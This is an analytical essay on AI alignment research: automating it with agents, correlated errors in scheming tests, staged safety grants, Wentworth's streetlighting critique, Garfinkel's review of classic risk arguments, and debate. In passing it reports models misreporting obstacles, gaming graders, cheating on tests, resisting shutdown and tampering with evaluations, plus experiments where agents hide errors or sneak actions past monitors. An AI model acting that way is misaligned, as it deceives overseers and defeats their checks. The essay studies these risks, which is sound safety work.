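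All three problems had precise statements long before the agents started, whereas much of alignment has none. Today's agents could easily prove the 2016 theorem about the off-switch game, and they might well have reached the 2024 result by dropping the theorem's assumptions one at a time to see which mattered. But before 2016 there was no list of assumptions to drop, and someone first had to decide that a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants was a useful way to think about switching it off.

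Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considered this step the main bottleneck. Writing in March, he expected agents to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Over the next 18 months, he thought they would only about double the speed at which people turn a vague worry into a precise question. For example, an agent can suggest 20 definitions of deceptive alignment, but a person still has to decide which one captures the danger. He expected agents to take over the choice of research directions last.

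Suppose a project takes ten months, four to find the right question and six to answer it. If agents make the first part twice as fast and the second part 20 times as fast, the project takes 2.3 months. Agents that answered questions instantly would save only another nine days. A person who could halve the remaining time spent finding the question would save a month, more than any number of extra agents could save by answering it faster.

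This is a version of the multiplicative model, and Africa draws the same conclusion from it. He would stop funding people mainly to carry out well-specified experiments and spend more on senior researchers with good taste. His forecast could fail if models can acquire taste by searching through many possibilities, which he considers possible. He also expected agents to take perhaps 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-defined theory than experiments, but that looks doubtful after this autumn's results.

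### Errors that reviewers miss

Even if people set the right questions, they must know whether they can rely on the answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if today's agents are not scheming.

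One reason is that developers can't directly measure how dangerous a powerful AI is, because they can't safely give it the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. People then have to judge how much they can infer about the real danger from a good result on a substitute. There is no reliable way to train agents to make that judgement when human judgement is flawed.

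The other reason is that many results can share one mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that the next model is scheming, and agents produce ten tests for scheming. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that lets any model pass them all. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher. Another thousand tests built on the same assumption would make almost no difference.

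Human researchers make both kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, partly because developers train them to produce work that people approve of. That training removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully.

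In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if it leads a company to release a dangerous AI.

Recent models give some support to these worries. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models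 on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that agents can start with research that reviewers can check. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason, and they cite the warning from Bowkis and colleagues. Human judgement is also a low standard to beat, since safety researchers working alone barely agreed on which proposals were better. If AI that outperforms the best human researchers arrives in 2027, people working without agents will have left most of the work undone by then.

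Bowkis and colleagues can accept all of this and still object that the measurable part is not enough for a safety assessment. A company with excellent scores on ten failures still has to decide whether there is an eleventh that nobody has thought to test. The good scores don't make that decision easier, and they may make people overconfident. Africa reports that Joe Carlsmith hopes people can check a safety case if it has several independent lines of evidence. It would be difficult to know how independent those lines are when the agents share the same training.

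Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to find ways to train agents for these judgements. Agents could practise on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of experiments, but nobody knows whether that skill would carry over. People could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, though existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine judgements that share a source of error. To measure the danger directly, they propose an experiment in which one team tells agents to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find the errors with AI help.

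### Grants of $100 million

Money is one thing that the field can now expect to have, and agents offer a way to spend it without first training hundreds of research leads. One proposal would have funders promise very large grants to anyone who can show that more AI labour produces more safety. The grant grows in stages:

| Stage | Computing and AI use | Staff and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
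| Show that the method works | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Expand it | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Run it at full scale | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million |

The proposal assumes short timelines and describes total spending on AI safety of $1 billion to $50 billion a year. Before the first stage, the funder and the researchers agree on a measure of safety and how much it must improve as spending rises. If it improves that much, the next grant follows quickly, perhaps within months. A funder would risk $19 million before committing the $108 million, and a team that succeeded would have to publish its method.

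Monitoring suits this kind of grant. One group of agents can try to sneak harmful actions past a monitor while another group improves the monitor, and both groups' work can be scored. Automated audits of models are another candidate. The proposal calls conceptual alignment research the "holy grail" but predicts that many attempts at it will fail early, because current models are surprisingly weak at it and researchers lack good tasks to train them on. Progress in conceptual research might also improve AI's general judgement, and so speed up capabilities.

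Agents may learn to raise the measure without making anything safer. The proposal accepts this risk and treats failure as useful evidence that the funder should stop, but that works only if somebody notices the failure. Bowkis and colleagues fear errors of a kind that reviewers miss. In that case, the measure would rise at every stage, both parties would find it convincing, and the funder would pay the $108 million. Hidden tests like those in the alignment experiment would give some protection, but the funder would need to pay different people to write them, and keep doing so as the agents improved.

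Such a grant pays for very little human judgement, since at full scale 93% of the money goes on computing and AI use. That is sensible for a problem on which agents do as well without a researcher's guidance as with it, but it is a poor way to fund work that has not yet been defined.

In the discussion of the additive and multiplicative models, one commenter suggested that before agents take over the research, people should work on making agents safe to use, on conceptual or political work that agents will not speed up much, and on problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones agents can solve. The commenter's example of the last kind was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. The thread appeared in 2025, and people who take this advice now may no longer have time to finish the work.

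## Judging a field by its people or by its problem: John Wentworth's 2024 critique

AI agents do best on alignment problems that come with a score. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth argued that most human researchers are similarly biased toward problems where they can show progress, and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

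Wentworth did not try to prove that claim. He thought answering every researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages, so *The Field of AI Alignment* links instead to his earlier series "Why Not Just…" and to an essay by Nate Soares on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment. He mostly took streetlighting as given and asked why it had happened. His explanation is sociological, and it depends on a judgement about the research itself that he made elsewhere.

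### How easy problems could win

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small but tangible results, and continues. Funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily measure how much they help humanity survive, so they keep paying him.

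This kind of selection can be strong. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and only those with something to show each year stay. If 10% of the people on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have something to show each year, 5 people are left on hard problems and 40 on easy ones after one year. After two years, 32 are left on easy problems and, on average, fewer than one on hard problems. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. But the numbers would be the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, which Wentworth explicitly allows for.

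He tells a similar story about companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI needs a safety strategy and consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is far too hard to combine with a race. The other's views can barely justify racing, so the company adopts a version of them that favors racing even more. The wish to race would explain the company's choice, but the second thinker could still be right.

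Wentworth also thought that individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. Suppose an AI guarding a vault learns to put a photograph of the contents in front of the security camera. A newcomer called Carol realises that no training method that relies on the camera can catch this. She wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to an easier problem. She then justifies this, for instance by saying that near-term AIs will solve the harder one. Wentworth thought it useless to refute her justification, because she would find another.

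This is the hardest part of his account to test, because someone with excellent reasons for choosing the easier problem would behave exactly as Carol does. One commenter doubted that people flinch like this, because the field rewards those who point out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier, people had openly said that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. Both commenters offered only personal impressions.

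### What an explanation of popularity can show

An account of why people hold a view does not show that the view is false, but it can change how much their agreement is worth. Suppose somebody judges, from the technical arguments alone, that a research agenda has a 30% chance of helping to align superintelligence. They then learn that the agenda is popular. What they should conclude depends on how agendas become popular:

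| Chance of becoming popular if useful | Chance of becoming popular if useless | Chance that a popular agenda is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 12.5% |

The first row applies to someone who trusts the field's judgement. If incentives make agendas popular whether or not they are useful, popularity is not evidence of usefulness, and the estimate goes back to 30%. That is a large change, but it does not affect the technical arguments.

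Wentworth's conclusion requires something like the last row, where popularity counts against an agenda. This would be right if the useful problems were mostly hard, because selecting for easy work would then select against useful work. But whether the useful problems are mostly hard is the object-level question he set aside at the start.

### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of the problem. He believed that most newcomers arrived through effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members were typical science students without enough technical knowledge to start on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, mainly because they know many mathematical tools to try on a new problem. He had tried training people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Soares also thought some fields need new people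 before they get new ideas, but Wentworth wanted the newcomers to form a mostly separate community as well.

Someone from MATS disputed Wentworth's account of recruitment, saying that only about 20% of fellows in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. Student groups came sixth among its sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures don't show who first interested fellows in the subject, since some might have joined a student club years before applying, but they are better evidence than Wentworth gave.

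Wentworth's evidence for physicists came from ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He wrote that the people there could see ways to attack the core problems and that many were making progress. But Bob also feels that he is making progress, and if that feeling is poor evidence in his case, it is in a physicist's too. One commenter reasonably asked what had come out of the conference half a year later. Without some independent check on results, the field could swap people who streetlight using experiments for people who streetlight using mathematics. A separate community would also have fewer outsiders to point this out.

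Part of Wentworth's remedy has since happened. MAISI is recruiting mathematicians, and Resolution is working on singular learning theory, which he thought was heading in a useful direction. But both organisations depend on the field's largest funder, so they are not the separate community he had in mind.

### The same method applied to theorists

One could easily tell a story like Wentworth's about theorists. Few experiments could prove them wrong, so they can stay loyal to an agenda for many years, and the people who remain are those who enjoy it most. One commenter guessed that sticking with unproductive agendas had done as much harm as streetlighting, and also noted that the lists of "core hard problems" Wentworth relied on all differ, so most people must be wrong about at least some of what is hard.

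Another theorist, whom MIRI had once supported, credited it with solid contributions but thought it had become something of an echo chamber, deferring too much to its founders and paying too little attention to earlier research. MIRI has produced one excellent theorem and no method that has made real systems noticeably safer. That record is as consistent with a hard problem and too little time as it is with this criticism.

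One reply parodied Wentworth's essay. In it, a physicist turned alignment researcher named John writes a post-mortem of the field to excuse his own programme's lack of empirical grounding, and finds it easier to dismiss other people's research than to read it. The parody is unfair, but it fits the known facts about as well as the story of Carol does, which suggests that stories about people's motives are too easy to make up.

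Theorists have objected when they were treated this way themselves. *What just happened*, a later retrospective of the field, criticised the field's leaders because they had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and, in its author's view, had done the reverse. Wei Dai replied in the comments that people are bad at strategy in general, citing MIRI, which had planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. The retrospective's author complained, fairly, that this hardly engaged with the post's argument. Empirical researchers had made much the same complaint about Wentworth.

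When people criticize a field they helped build, their testimony is more useful than guesses about other people's motives. A well-known paper on cooperation between programs builds on a result by one early contributor to agent foundations. That contributor wrote in the same discussion that the subject has little connection to the AIs companies are now developing. The contributor called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but disliked overselling it. The retrospective's author defended the search for simple theories of intelligence by arguing that nobody before Newton or Darwin would have expected simple theories of motion or life. But those are selected successes, and the author accepted that some fields stay messy.

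### What empirical researchers replied

The most common reply was that researchers who work on tractable problems can find out when they are wrong. One critic described theoretical agent foundations as a castle in the clouds and thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He respected Paul Christiano but was very sceptical of his attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and he expected the same of alignment. Yann LeCun has pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Defenders of theory can cite Shannon and Turing in reply, so history does not settle the matter either.

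Another commenter sympathised with the drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight. The joke works because the drunk knows where he lost them, whereas alignment researchers don't know where the solution is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the light, where a search has a 50% chance of finding them if they are there. Otherwise they are in the dark park, where a search would find them 5% of the time. Searching under the light then has a 10% chance of success overall, compared with 4% for the park. The light is the better place to search unless the chance that the keys are there is below about 9%.

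That calculation applies to the first searcher. If hundreds of people are already under the light, one more adds very little, and the park may be the better place for a newcomer. In the discussion, a theorist similarly argued that empirical work is valuable but far less neglected than theory. Because so few of the field's technical staff work on theory, this argument is a stronger case for foundational research than the claim that everybody else is wasting their time.

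Others thought Wentworth was asking too much of a field. According to one commenter, at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference do nothing to bring general AI closer, yet capabilities have advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that in alignment the most popular work was also useless. The commenter answered that this had long been true of capabilities research, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how language models improve with scale. The comparison shows that a field can progress even when most of its work is poor and its researchers admire the wrong papers, but it doesn't show that alignment has undervalued work comparable to GPT-2.

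Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, which he said was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as people seemed to have. His complaint here was that researchers were too slow, which differs from streetlighting because more time or more people might help. He still dismissed several other programmes, including work on overseeing stronger AIs and attempts to produce deceptive models in the laboratory for study.

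He allowed that frightening demonstrations might have value as propaganda. One of ILIAD's organisers was kinder, guessing that they probably influence policy much more than long conceptual essays do. This is plausible, and a demonstration can influence policy without solving any hard problem. If governments respond by slowing AI development, theorists also gain time. But the demonstrations would then be a policy success, and it would be a mistake to count them as progress on alignment itself.

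The case for empirical work has also improved since 2024, because current models show many of the failures that theorists warned about. Some resist shutdown, some cheat on tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test worked. An agent that tampers with its own evaluation is doing a crude version of what worried Carol, so people who study such agents are no longer obviously avoiding the hard problem. But they can't study failures that nobody has caught, which include Carol's worst case.

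### Garfinkel's complaint about the classic arguments

Doubts about the field's habits go back further. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that very few sceptical experts had gone through the classic case for an AI catastrophe point by point. That case came mainly from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. It had persuaded many people to join the field and helped to move millions of dollars.

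Newer arguments had received even less attention. Christiano had published a short account of how AI could go wrong, and Robin Hanson had replied that it resembled a problem economists already study, that of hiring someone whose interests differ from your own. Hanson argued that nothing in the economics literature suggests that a smarter doctor or mechanic is worse to hire. Christiano responded, and the exchange gradually ended. Garfinkel wanted someone to study the economics properly before such an argument became the main reason to spend large sums.

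He thought critics had stayed quiet partly because they did not feel expert enough. They assumed someone had already dealt with their doubts, perhaps in a private document, and took wide acceptance as a sign of careful checking. The interviewer compared this to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier verdicts instead of relying on their own.

Suppose good and bad arguments are equally common, and a reader judging alone is right 70% of the time. Readers announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two approve, a third reader with private doubts should still approve, because two favourable judgements outweigh one unfavourable one. Every later reader is in the same position, so a thousand approvals contain no more evidence than the first two. If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the next two. A bad argument then has about a 16% chance of winning general approval,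 however many people read it. If a thousand readers judged for themselves, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Garfinkel took this explanation as a reason to check the arguments, which he then did. One argument was that most possible goals for a powerful AI would be dangerous, so a dangerous goal was likely. He replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't pick designs at random. He also thought the classic arguments relied too much on sudden jumps in the ability of a single system.

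He thought an argument with such flaws could still have a true conclusion, just as a theorem may be true despite a gap in its published proof, which somebody may be able to fill. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold, but he still supported expanding the field. He joked that society should spend at least five times as much on long-term AI safety and governance as a studio spent on the animated film *The Boss Baby*.

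Garfinkel also predicted that if AI progressed gradually, milder or failed attempts at deception would appear before any catastrophic ones. He already had one example, a robotic gripper that had only seemed to be holding an object. The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction well. They also weaken his doubts about whether the danger was real, because they show AI systems doing some of the things the classic arguments described.

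### When facts about people are worth having

Sociological evidence is most useful to people who cannot judge the work themselves. Open Philanthropy found few people able to assess logical induction, and a donor with no technical advisers is even less equipped to judge such work. That donor can still ask who checked a result, whether the reviewers depend on the same funder, and what the researchers have abandoned.

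An argument about incentives is also useful when it predicts a particular error that somebody can look for. If Wentworth is right about Alice, the field should be full of failed projects that nobody wrote up. One commenter compared this to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wasted effort on studies that others had already tried and never reported. A funder could test the idea cheaply by asking former grantees what they gave up and why. If few of the failures have been published, paying people to write them up would help whether or not Wentworth is right about streetlighting.

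Some first-hand evidence supports this part of Wentworth's account. One junior researcher blamed burnout on the pressure to keep producing papers, and another said that short grants had made that habit harder to give up. Someone from MATS wanted to offer fellows one or two years of funding to explore, without having to show results every six months. These people were describing their own choices, so their evidence is better than a guess about Carol's motives. Their accounts also resemble the familiar complaint about academics who need publications to get jobs.

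Track records help in comparing people when results come quickly enough. Hanson has distinguished between trying to be proved right and trying to say what is popular, and one commenter applied this to alignment. When results take years, saying what is popular is often the more rewarding strategy. Nobody yet has a record of aligning an AI more capable than people, so a researcher's past success shows only that they are good at related work.

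### Debate, judged twice

Debate, the subject Bob chose, shows how judging a field by its people can differ from judging it by its problem. The institutions behind debate are a reason for suspicion. Geoffrey Irving proposed the method with Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, while they were at OpenAI, a company that would benefit from a safety method compatible with building stronger models. Both AISI, where Irving later worked, and Resolution, which he now leads, support research on it. As for the problem itself, after eight years nobody has a good answer to the long, confusing arguments that defeated Beth Barnes's experiments.

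A cautious outsider would therefore discount the optimism of debate's supporters. But Irving says openly that Barnes's problem is unsolved, and AISI publishes a list of its theorem's weaknesses. People who were avoiding the hard part would be unlikely to draw attention to it.

Debate can be judged in more detail by its technical assumptions. It needs a critic that can find the flaw in a false argument, training that produces such a critic, and a judge whose mistakes the debaters can't exploit.

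| Question | Institutions and record | Technical assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Does debate work for short arguments? | Supporters may be too optimistic | Plausibly, if the critic learns to search for flaws |
| Does it work for very long arguments? | Doubtful after eight years | No, if neither side can find the flaw |
| What should a new researcher do? | Perhaps choose another agenda | Work on long arguments or on how critics learn |

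The technical judgement distinguishes between parts of debate research that the institutional judgement discounts equally. Wentworth's criticism may be fair if Bob is refining debates about short arguments that a judge can already follow. But if Bob is looking into flaws that neither side can find, he is working on the hard part, even with the same job title and funder. One commenter added that the known theoretical objections do not rule out an untidy combination of methods, and thought that people often give up at the first apparent obstacle.

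If someone proved that a new set of rules defeats long false arguments under realistic conditions, the technical verdict would change even though every fact about Irving and the organisations he has worked for stayed the same. Those facts would still help a funder choose someone with no stake in the method to check the proof.
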